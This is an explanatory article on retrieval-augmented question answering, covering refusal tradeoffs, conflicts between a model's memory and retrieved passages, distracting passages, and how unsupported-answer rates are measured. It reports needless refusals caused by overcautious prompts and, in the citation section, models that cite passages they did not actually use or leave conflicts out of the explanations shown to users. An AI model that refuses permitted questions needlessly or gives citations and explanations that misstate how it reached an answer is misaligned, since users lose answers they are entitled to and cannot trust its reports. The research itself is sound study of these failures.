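| Sufficient passages (*s*) | Unsupported answers avoided per 100 questions | Extra needless refusals per 100 questions | Refusals per answer avoided |
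|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 13.8 | 17.2 |

The better the search, the more needless refusals a cautious prompt causes for each unsupported answer it prevents. A builder who tightened the prompt to compensate for a weak retriever should therefore reconsider it after improving the search. At *s* = 90%, the cautious model is worth choosing only if one unsupported answer does more harm than 17 needless refusals. That could be true for a tool that gives drug doses, but it is very unlikely for one that answers questions about office hours.

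Builders can also have the system show the closest passages when it declines to answer, so that the manager who gets a needless refusal can still read the appendix and find the four weeks.

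## When the model's memory overrides the passages

The fourth premise is that when the passages are sufficient, the model uses them correctly and adds nothing. It fails if the model gives an answer it learned in training even though a passage in its prompt gives a different one.

### Conflict, gap-filling and agreement

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a current example. Argentina were the men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match has learned "Argentina", while a newly retrieved match report gives "Spain". Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, meaning that the passage supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another.

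| Situation | What the passage contains | What the model learned | What a context-only instruction requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Spain won | Argentina are champions | "Spain" |
| Gap | A description of the stadium | Argentina are champions | Abstention |
| Agreement | Spain won | Spain won | "Spain" |

A model that answers "Argentina" in the second row has filled a gap from memory, which breaks the third premise. In the third row, the right answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage, so a system that answers from memory can pass every test until a fact changes. To check whether the model uses the passage, a tester has to alter the passage and see whether the answer changes too.

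A conflict also requires that the model has learned something about the question. *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checks this by asking each question ten times without a passage. The answer counts as known if at least seven responses are right, and as unknown if none are. When Llama 3 70B was given passages that conflicted with known answers, answering from memory was clearly its most common error.

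Such conflicts are therefore rare with a private handbook and more likely when the documents cover public matters, such as laws, prices or office-holders.

### Swapped names and rewritten passages

Researchers usually create conflicts artificially, and their method strongly affects the result. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names. In a passage about the First World War, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

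*M* = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

Here *p*_o is the share of responses that still give the original answer, and *p*_s is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes responses that give neither, which were common.

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a language model, to answer from one retrieved passage. A version trained on Google queries rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and reverted to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on news questions reverted in up to 75% of cases. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

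Training explained much of this. Models trained with poorly matched passages relied more on memory, presumably because those passages had often been useless. Adding examples with swapped names to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Google queries for a model trained with many passages per question.

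Swapping names can leave a passage that barely makes sense. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the sentence supports. Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write coherent passages from scratch in support of a false answer. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 3.7% for ChatGPT. It rose to 65.4% for GPT-4 when one passage supported the false answer and another supported the model's own.

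Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two kinds of conflict on the same 31 open models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the passage's answer, by between 1 and 57 percentage points (median 19). The form of the question sometimes mattered more. Changing an ordinary question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points for Qwen3-14B. A rate measured with one template is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with another.

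These studies mostly cover cases where the passage is false and the model's memory is right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also tested the reverse in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records. When the passage was right and the model's memory wrong, six models of the time kept the wrong answer in 4–7% of cases. When the passage was false and the memory right, they followed the passage in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases.

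Models followed a passage less often when they were confident in their own answer or when the passage's figure was far from the correct one. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 30 mg when the passage gave that figure, and 45 mg when the passage was altered to say 45 mg. When the passage gave 12 mg or 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg.

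### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies seem to disagree because they mixed up different situations. If the prompt contains only a passage and a question, the quality of the passage should matter most. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, how well the model learned the fact should matter most. If the instruction specifies which source to use, that should outweigh both.

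The tests used 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Jeripity Venkata sorted them into three equal groups by the number of Wikipedia page views for their subject. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. There were three main set-ups:

- **Single source.** The false sentence came first, followed by the question.
- **Competition.** The model first answered without any passage. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message announced that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.
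- **Task.** For 100 questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. The first column of figures averages the three groups.

| Model | Single source | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, popular subjects | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
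|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 100% | 50.6% |

When given a single false sentence, four of the five models nearly always followed it, even without an instruction to prefer it. Llama 4 Maverick rejected the sentence more often, mainly when the subject was popular. Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

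The "only the document" column is closest to a context-only pipeline, and in it the models never gave the remembered answer. The last two columns appear to leave out responses that matched neither answer. Even counting those responses, every model followed the document at least 91% of the time in each popularity group. With about 100 questions per model, the true override rate could still be as high as about 3%.

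The middle columns matter for chat assistants because a model that has already answered a question from memory is less likely to accept a passage that contradicts its answer. The earlier answer had much effect on GPT-5.5 only when it was part of the conversation history. The model then followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time, compared with 98.2% when a single message told it what it had said before. Jeripity Venkata did not test whether a context-only instruction overcomes an earlier answer. Until someone does, builders could leave earlier answers out of the prompt when new passages arrive.

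The framework is only partly tested. Every test passage was a single assertive sentence, so the claim that a passage's quality decides the simplest case rests on earlier work, though the comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues supports it. Real retrieved text also differs from these tests. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that conflicts are rare in such text and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject what they are given. For current models with a clear instruction and a short prompt, memory probably adds little to *m*, the rate at which a generator misuses sufficient passages.

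### Longer prompts

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested the effect of prompt length on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they collected 300 questions, about people and other entities, that the model consistently answered the same way from memory. They then inserted a passage that either agreed or conflicted with that answer, and padded the prompt with irrelevant text.

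Both models gave the passage's answer less often when it conflicted with their memory. The difference grew with prompt length and reached 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. When passages conflicted with memory, the share of answers from memory also rose with prompt length.

At shorter lengths the pattern is less regular. Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens of unrelated prose between a false statement and the question. This lowered the share of answers that followed the statement by as much as 39 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model and 28 in one Qwen3 model, but raised it in several others, including one of the older Pythia models, where it rose from 29% to 93%.

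In a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the one that contained the answer. When that document was right and the model's memory wrong, Claude Opus followed the document in 77.8% of cases, down from 90.1%. Most of the additional errors matched neither the document nor the model's memory, so the extra text seems to have caused confusion more than a return to memorized answers. None of these tests covers the newest models, and it is unclear whether the near-perfect rates in Jeripity Venkata's experiment would hold with 20 passages.

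### Copying heads and stored facts

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text through a stack of layers. At each position it keeps a vector, and every layer adds something to it. A simplified account of a conflict goes like this:

1. Attention heads, which move information between positions, bring in material from the passages. Some of them, called copying heads, mainly carry over the words they attend to. They push the vector towards "Spain".
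2. Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. They store many of the associations learned in training, and push the vector towards "Argentina".
3. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next word. Whichever push was stronger determines the more likely answer.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this imbalance in Llama 2 7B, using responses that people had labelled as faithful or hallucinated. They computed two scores for each generated token:

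context score = cos(**e**, **x**)

memory score = JSD(*q*_before, *q*_after)

In the first, **e** is the average vector of the passage tokens that a head attends to most, and **x** is the vector of the generated token. The score is high if the generated token resembles those passage tokens. In the second, *q*_before and *q*_after are the word probabilities the vector would give before and after a feed-forward layer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they differ, so the score is high if the layer changed the prediction a lot.

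Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, memory scores were higher in the hallucinated responses. The heads had usually attended to the right text, but the model more often lost that information before it reached the output. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the remembered answer and the passage's answer become clearly distinct only in the second half of the network.

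To test for causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the suspect feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that these parts matter for faithful answers, but not that they caused any particular hallucination. The labelled hallucinations also include errors unrelated to a conflict between the model's memory and the passages.

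The division of labour is less clear than the account suggests. Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers they studied with little effect on the model's predictions, and suspects that attention weights store knowledge too. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can push the model towards either its memory or the passage, depending on the prompt. They switched off heads one at a time in Gemma 2B, a small open model. Switching off one head raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 when the conflict was a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the conflict was a coherent false passage.

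This makes the model hard to steer by editing its heads. Li and colleagues tried to restore the model's remembered answer when the passage was coherent but false. Switching off the most effective head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14, probably because changes in early layers altered what later heads did.

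Their method, JuICE, first uses as few as four examples to select a few attention heads that have a consistent effect across different kinds of conflict. It then runs the model twice, recording these heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them to the same heads in the second. Depending on the heads and the scaling, this favours either memory or the passage. JuICE outperformed the other methods in most of their tests on six open models, and could almost completely reverse the models' tendency to repeat a false passage.

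### Context-aware decoding

Another approach leaves the network alone and changes how the system picks each word. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), computes the next word's probabilities with and without the passages, then favours words that the passages made more likely:

p(*y*) ∝ p(*y* | passages, question)^(1+*α*) / p(*y* | question)^*α*

Both probabilities also depend on the words generated so far. With *α* = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and a larger *α* gives the passages more weight. Suppose a match report has raised the probability of "Spain", but not by enough to overtake "Argentina". With invented figures and *α* = 1:

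| Next word | Without the report | With the report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Spain | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

The model now answers "Spain". The original tests on knowledge conflicts used *α* = 1, according to *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024). *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that the method takes twice as much computation as normal generation, because every word needs two passes through the model.

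The formula boosts anything that the passages make more likely, even if they don't answer the question. Suppose the prompt for the contractor question contains only the employees' leave chapter. Without any passages, the model might start to abstain with probability 0.95 and say "sixteen" with probability 0.05. The chapter might change these to 0.6 and 0.4, so the model would still abstain. With *α* = 1, "sixteen" scores 0.4² / 0.05 = 3.2 and abstention scores 0.6² / 0.95 = 0.38, which gives "sixteen" a probability of 89%. These invented figures show how a method that lowers *m* could raise *g*, the rate of answering without sufficient passages.

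Later versions apply the boost more selectively. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) measures how much the passages change the probabilities. If the change is small and the model is confident, the method uses the output the model would give without the passages. This avoids damaging answers that were already right, but it would not help with the contractor question, where the chapter changes the probabilities a lot.

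Augenstein's group compared techniques for managing conflicts, from prompting to interventions inside the model, and found no clear winner. Larger models used context better on average, but a smaller one could beat them with the technique that suited it best. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the scores of words that the source supports, but it requires access to the model's raw scores, so it is hard to use through a commercial API. For the many builders who rely on such APIs, the written instruction is the main tool, and it was enough in Jeripity Venkata's short prompts.

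### When the passage is false

A model can be right to override a passage, such as one that wrongly gives the maximum dose of olanzapine as 300 mg. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticizes methods such as context-aware decoding for assuming that the passage is trustworthy. When the passage and the model's memory conflict, a system generally can't determine in advance whether the memory is outdated or the passage is faulty.

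Wu and colleagues tried using the model's confidence to choose between its answers with and without the passage. The system ranked each answer's confidence against that of other answers produced the same way, then kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The rate of errors from following false passages fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the rate of errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

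Those figures come from a dataset with far more false passages than a normal collection. They imply that the method reduces errors only if the passage, rather than the model's memory, is wrong in at least about a quarter of conflicts. Passages may be wrong that often on the open web, where anyone can publish a false page, but probably not in a maintained set of company documents, which will usually be newer than the model's memory.

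In a context-only task, however, the question is what the documents say. If the passage gives 300 mg, the supported answer is that the document gives 300 mg, just as "Madrid" was the supported answer when Fasolino's altered passages placed the Eiffel Tower there. If the model answered 20 mg without explaining the change, a reader who checked the citation would find a different number.

The model can still warn the reader. A builder could add a sentence to the prompt such as "If a passage looks wrong, report what it says, state that it may be mistaken, and do not substitute your own figure." The doubt comes from parametric knowledge, so the instruction has to allow it explicitly. For drug doses, it may be safer to leave the figure out of the answer and show the reader the document.

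We can't expect such a warning for the outdated appendix that gives contractors six weeks, because the model has no memory that could conflict with the old figure.

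## When the model misreads or misattributes the passages

The fourth premise also fails when a model tries to use the passages but misreads them or credits the wrong one. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of a complete pipeline into 16 types. The table lists six errors that could occur with the handbook and matches each to the closest of those types.

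| Error | Handbook example | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a near-miss passage for the answer | "Sixteen weeks" for a contractor, although the appendix is also in the prompt | Misinterpretation |
| Joining facts that do not belong together | "Four weeks on full pay", when only employees get full pay | Misinterpretation |
| Overlooking a passage | Only the employees' figure, when the question asked about both groups | Incomplete answer |
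| Dropping a condition or date | "Four weeks", when the appendix requires a year's service | Incomplete answer |
| Choosing silently between contradictory passages | "Four weeks", when another undated appendix in the prompt gives six | None |
| Citing the wrong passage | "Four weeks", with a citation to the employees' chapter | None |

The last two have no match because the classification leaves out faults in the documents and does not cover citations.

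### How common misreading is

Leung and colleagues ran their pipeline on 3,108 English questions about financial, legal and medical documents. A language model classified 832 of the answers as wrong and assigned each to a pipeline stage and an error type. It attributed 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the generator. They then changed the chunking to follow sentences, passed more chunks to the generator, and repeated the test.

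| Generator error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 178 | 164 |
| Fabricated content | 34 | 53 |
| Incomplete answer | 17 | 26 |
| Numerical error | 16 | 19 |
| Answer to a different question | 14 | 8 |
| Failure to abstain | 6 | 5 |
| Reliance on memory | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong order of events | 3 | 13 |
| All generator errors | 272 | 288 |
| All errors, every stage | 832 | 534 |

Better search removed over a third of all errors but hardly any of the misreadings. Some questions that had failed earlier in the pipeline probably now reached the generator with the right text, which it then misread.

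The counts are rough. When people labelled a sample of the errors, they agreed with the language model on the stage in 57.8% of cases and on the type in 40.3%. The language model attributed 122 errors in that sample to the generator, but people agreed on only 62 of them. The count of six failures to abstain is also too low. In one case, the generator answered that a company's shares traded in New York because irrelevant passages mentioned the city. The documents did not name an exchange, so it should have declined to answer, but the classification counts this as a reranking error.

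### Distracting passages

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a near-miss passage tempts a model to answer. They gave the model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | *q*, *p*)

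This is the rate *g* from earlier, the chance that the model answers without sufficient passages, for a prompt with a single passage. It also includes answers from the model's memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

A passage counted as hard if its score was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. Across seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding one weak passage to prompts that already contained the right passage lowered accuracy on Google queries by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding one hard passage instead lowered it by about 6 to 11 points. Size gave limited protection, since a hard passage still lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 81.1% to 75.2%.

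Some of the most distracting passages mention a wrong answer and reject it. One test question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another passage, written by a language model for the test, describes the "misconception" that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both, the small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The ranking of passages from most to least distracting was largely similar across models, but the scores themselves differed. The misconception passage had a distraction score of 1.0 for two of the smallest models and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

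Reasoning models have this problem too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that they wrote more and answered less accurately as the distracting text became more similar to the question.

### Does better search leave worse passages?

When the collection lacks the answer, better search may replace harmless unrelated text with passages that seem relevant but don't answer the question, making the generator more likely to answer when it should decline.

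Experiments support the first part of this argument. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were more distracting, on average, the higher they ranked. Adding a cross-encoder raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) compared BM25 and embedding search, each with and without a reranker. The pipelines that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. With embedding search, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten.

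The conclusion about unanswerable questions is an inference. Amiraz and colleagues discarded every question for which the search found no relevant passage, so all the near misses they studied came up alongside an answer. They also scored passages one at a time, whereas a generator receives several together. The extra hallucinations with embedding search on HaluBench are consistent with the inference, but that study did not test a reranker.

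Unrelated text may also do harm, contrary to the argument's assumption. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested small models on questions they could answer without help. Adding passages made them fail many of these questions, and whether the passages were ideal or noisy made no significant difference for models below 7 billion parameters.

Better search probably does raise *g*, but that isn't a reason to avoid it. In the earlier invented example, where *s* rose from 70% to 85%, *g* would have to rise from 50% to 95% before the overall rate of unsupported answers got worse. For questions the collection cannot answer, better search can't find the missing support, so a higher *g* means more unsupported answers. Builders should retest those questions separately after any search upgrade.

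### Pruning and training against near misses

The obvious remedy is to remove distracting passages before the generator reads them. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested how much this helps in prompts of about 128,000 tokens. Each prompt had one passage with the answer. The rest was a mixture of hard passages, which BM25 had retrieved for the question but which lacked the answer, and either random Wikipedia text or filler sentences.

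Accuracy fell most steeply as the share of hard passages rose from zero to 10%. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, that first tenth caused 58% of the total loss. Gao and colleagues explain this with a simplified formula for the model's attention:

attention on the right passage = 1 / [1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*]

Here *p* is the share of distracting text that is hard. The constant *a* is the pull this text would have if it were all easy, *b* is the pull it would have if it were all hard, and *c* covers the rest of the prompt. In the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that find relevant text, a hard token had about 340 times the pull of a filler token. At *p* = 0.1, the hard passages therefore accounted for about 97% of the distracting pull, and adding more hard passages changed little.

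The same curve limits the benefit of partial pruning. In a test on two small models, Gao and colleagues shortened prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 by removing either mainly hard passages or mainly random ones. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved almost equally with both methods, so the gain came from the shorter prompt. Removing hard passages clearly helped more only when almost no hard passages were left.

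An ordinary pipeline's prompt is far shorter, so the numbers may not apply there. But most irrelevant passages that pass a good reranker are probably near misses, and removing one of several may help little. Near misses are also hard to filter by score because the reranker rated them highly.

Amiraz and colleagues instead trained the generator on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. Half of the examples had no relevant passage, but the target was still the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on Google queries, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% when no passage was relevant, and from 56.7% to 59.8% when one was. Training on ordinary reranked passages gave higher accuracy when a relevant passage was present, at 63.2%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from answers that a context-only instruction forbids. Training the model to abstain when no passage is relevant would suit a context-only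 pipeline better.

### Joining facts wrongly

In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a model was asked what sentences two defendants received. It correctly answered that M. Ward got four years, but added that Q. Ruiz could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days. Ruiz had been sentenced to five years. Such errors are hard to catch because a checker can find each piece of the answer somewhere in the passages.

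Similar names make misattributions more likely. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports six false answers from one system, all of which mixed up people with the same surname. When asked about Monica Lozano, the system listed companies connected with Mariano and Santiago Lozano. That system translated questions into database queries, so the confusion arose in the lookup, but a generator that reads passages about all three people could make the same mistake.

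Anthropic's advice to have the model quote before answering might help. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model copies out the relevant text, then answers from a new prompt containing only the quotations and the question. This removes most of the near-miss text. But a quotation, like a chunk, can lose the words that identify whom it concerns, and it is unclear how much the technique reduces faulty combinations.

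### Does position still matter?

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made a passage's position the best-known reason models overlook it. The study gave models several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) lists GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 among the affected models. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

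That figure is out of date. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, using 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Most models still did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering varied less across positions. But the other documents were random, so the test was easier than finding the answer among passages that are related to the question but don't answer it.

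Cuconasu and colleagues tested real search results by arranging the top five passages from embedding search and a reranker in different orders, with the question at the end. The table gives the accuracy for 1,500 questions.

| Order of the passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best first | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Best last, next to the question | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 74.6% |
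| Best in the positions where the model reads most accurately | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Best in the positions where distractors do least harm | 70.8% | 75.5% |

No passage order was significantly better than a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that relevant and distracting passages both rank near the top, so a favourable position increases the influence of both. Their controlled tests support this. A hard distractor misled Qwen more often at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle, and useful passages also had more effect in those positions.

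Reordering is therefore not worth much effort in a pipeline that keeps five passages. Position may matter more in training. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) shows that if the hardest distractors always come first, a model does best by discounting early positions. Developers who fine-tune a generator on ranked passages might accidentally train it to do this, and shuffling the passages should prevent it.

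The position of the question can still greatly affect accuracy. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed each maths problem in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other text. Some 2026 models did very badly, and Kimi k2.5 solved only 40% of the problems. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Builders can easily apply this by putting the question after the passages.

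### Dropped conditions and dates

An answer can be incomplete even if every word in it comes from a passage. If the appendix requires a year's service, "four weeks" could mislead a manager whose contractor started last month. A model can also compare dates incorrectly. Leung and colleagues asked one which of two companies changed its board first. It gave December 2021 for one and October 2021 for the other, then named the December company. The October date was also wrong, because that change happened in September.

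Whether an answer needs to state a condition depends on the question. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a policy on who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. A colleague or union representative may always come, while a family member or an adviser from Citizens Advice, a British charity, may come "depending on the HR procedure where you work". An answer to "Who can accompany her?" needs to include that condition. Another question asks who can come besides the colleague and the union representative, if the HR policy allows it. That question already states the condition, so the answer only needs to name the family member and the adviser.

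The benchmark's reference answer to that second question lists all four people and applies the condition only to the adviser. A model that reads the policy correctly could therefore lose points, which is a reason to check the reference answers before attributing errors to the generator.

Leung and colleagues suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones to avoid incomplete answers, and using explicit timelines for dates, but they did not test either suggestion.

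### Contradictory passages

Joren and colleagues define contradictory passages as insufficient, so a model that picks one without mentioning the conflict also breaks the third premise. The most useful response that the two appendices support is to report both figures and state that they conflict.

Models often notice contradictions only when asked to look for them. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) inserted contradictions into tax problems. The four most accurate models abstained on only 0–15% of these problems when solving them, but flagged 75–83% when asked to check the same facts for consistency. One problem stated that a couple filed their 2017 taxes both jointly and separately. GPT-5 mini calculated a tax of $6,621 without mentioning the conflict, but identified it when asked to verify the input. A separate check before answering is therefore a promising remedy, though it requires another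 model call.

A simpler option is to say in the prompt that the sources may conflict. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) found that this improved most models' answers and their identification of conflicts. It helped least when only some of the answers in the sources conflicted.

Reasoning also helps. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents when it answered without reasoning. But a model may still omit the conflict from its final response. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested conflicts between documents and a model's memory. The conflict appeared much more often in the reasoning of Gemini and two open models than in the explanations shown to the user.

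### Citations that the model did not use

A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. Suppose a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then looks for a passage that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, and the response looks the same as if the model had used the passage. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

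Such an answer is still supported, but it may not change when the document does. A model can't answer questions about a private handbook from memory, so the more likely fault is that it carelessly matches its answer to the wrong passage. For example, it might take "four weeks" from the appendix but cite a passage about a four-week notice period.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of matching using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for retrieval. BM25 found 30 passages for each question, and a reranker kept five. After the model answered with citations, they copied a few words of a cited statement into another passage and ran the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

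*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. When the test used a passage the model had already cited for another statement, the model cited that passage somewhere in the answer every time, even in the control. High rates for such passages can therefore be an artefact, which casts doubt on the 55% figure.

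When Khan and Bhuyan altered passages the model had not previously cited, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9–15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set of web texts. The control rate for these passages was zero. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

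This shows that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but it does not prove that the original answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the copied words, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes, as Sun and colleagues did.

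Training a model to give correct answers does not fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third moved them slightly more often. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing the model during training whenever a citation follows the copied words.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the model returns only the number of a passage and the software prints that passage word for word, so the answer cannot differ from its source. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but a manager who sees the text of the leave chapter may notice the word "employees". However, this design cannot combine passages, so it could not work out how much less leave a contractor gets than an employee.

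## Rates of unsupported answers in complete systems

In a complete system, any of the four premises can fail, but the user sees only the final answer. To measure how often answers are unsupported, researchers have to compare each one with the retrieved passages claim by claim.

### Counting unsupported claims

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims.
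2. Compare each claim with the passages. The checker can be an entailment model (a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another), a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, or a person.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Suppose the pipeline answers, "Contractors in Ireland get four weeks of parental leave on full pay after a year's service." The appendix gives the four weeks and the year's service but doesn't mention pay. Two of the three claims are supported, so the support rate is 67%, but the whole answer counts as unsupported because one claim fails. Counting whole answers therefore makes long answers look much worse. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, about 40% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one such claim.

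Splitting an answer can also hide errors. If a checker receives "They get sixteen weeks" without the sentence that identifies "they" as contractors, the chapter on employees will seem to support it.

When answers have citations, researchers often check each sentence against the passage it cites. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) gives a sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. A system that gives few citations, but accurate ones, can therefore have high precision even when most of its answer is unsupported.

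### How abstention changes the rate

The rate also depends on what happens to questions that the system declines. Here are two invented systems, each given 100 questions:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Declined | Unsupported, share of questions | Unsupported, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 15 | 25 | 15% | 20% |
| System B | 40 | 13 | 47 | 13% | 24.5% |

System B gives fewer unsupported answers in total, but they make up a larger share of the answers it gives. The share of questions that receive an unsupported answer is *u* in the earlier formula, and it is the better measure of total harm. The share of answers that are unsupported is more relevant to a user who has just received one. A vendor could truthfully advertise whichever rate is lower, so neither is of much use without the number of questions the system declined.

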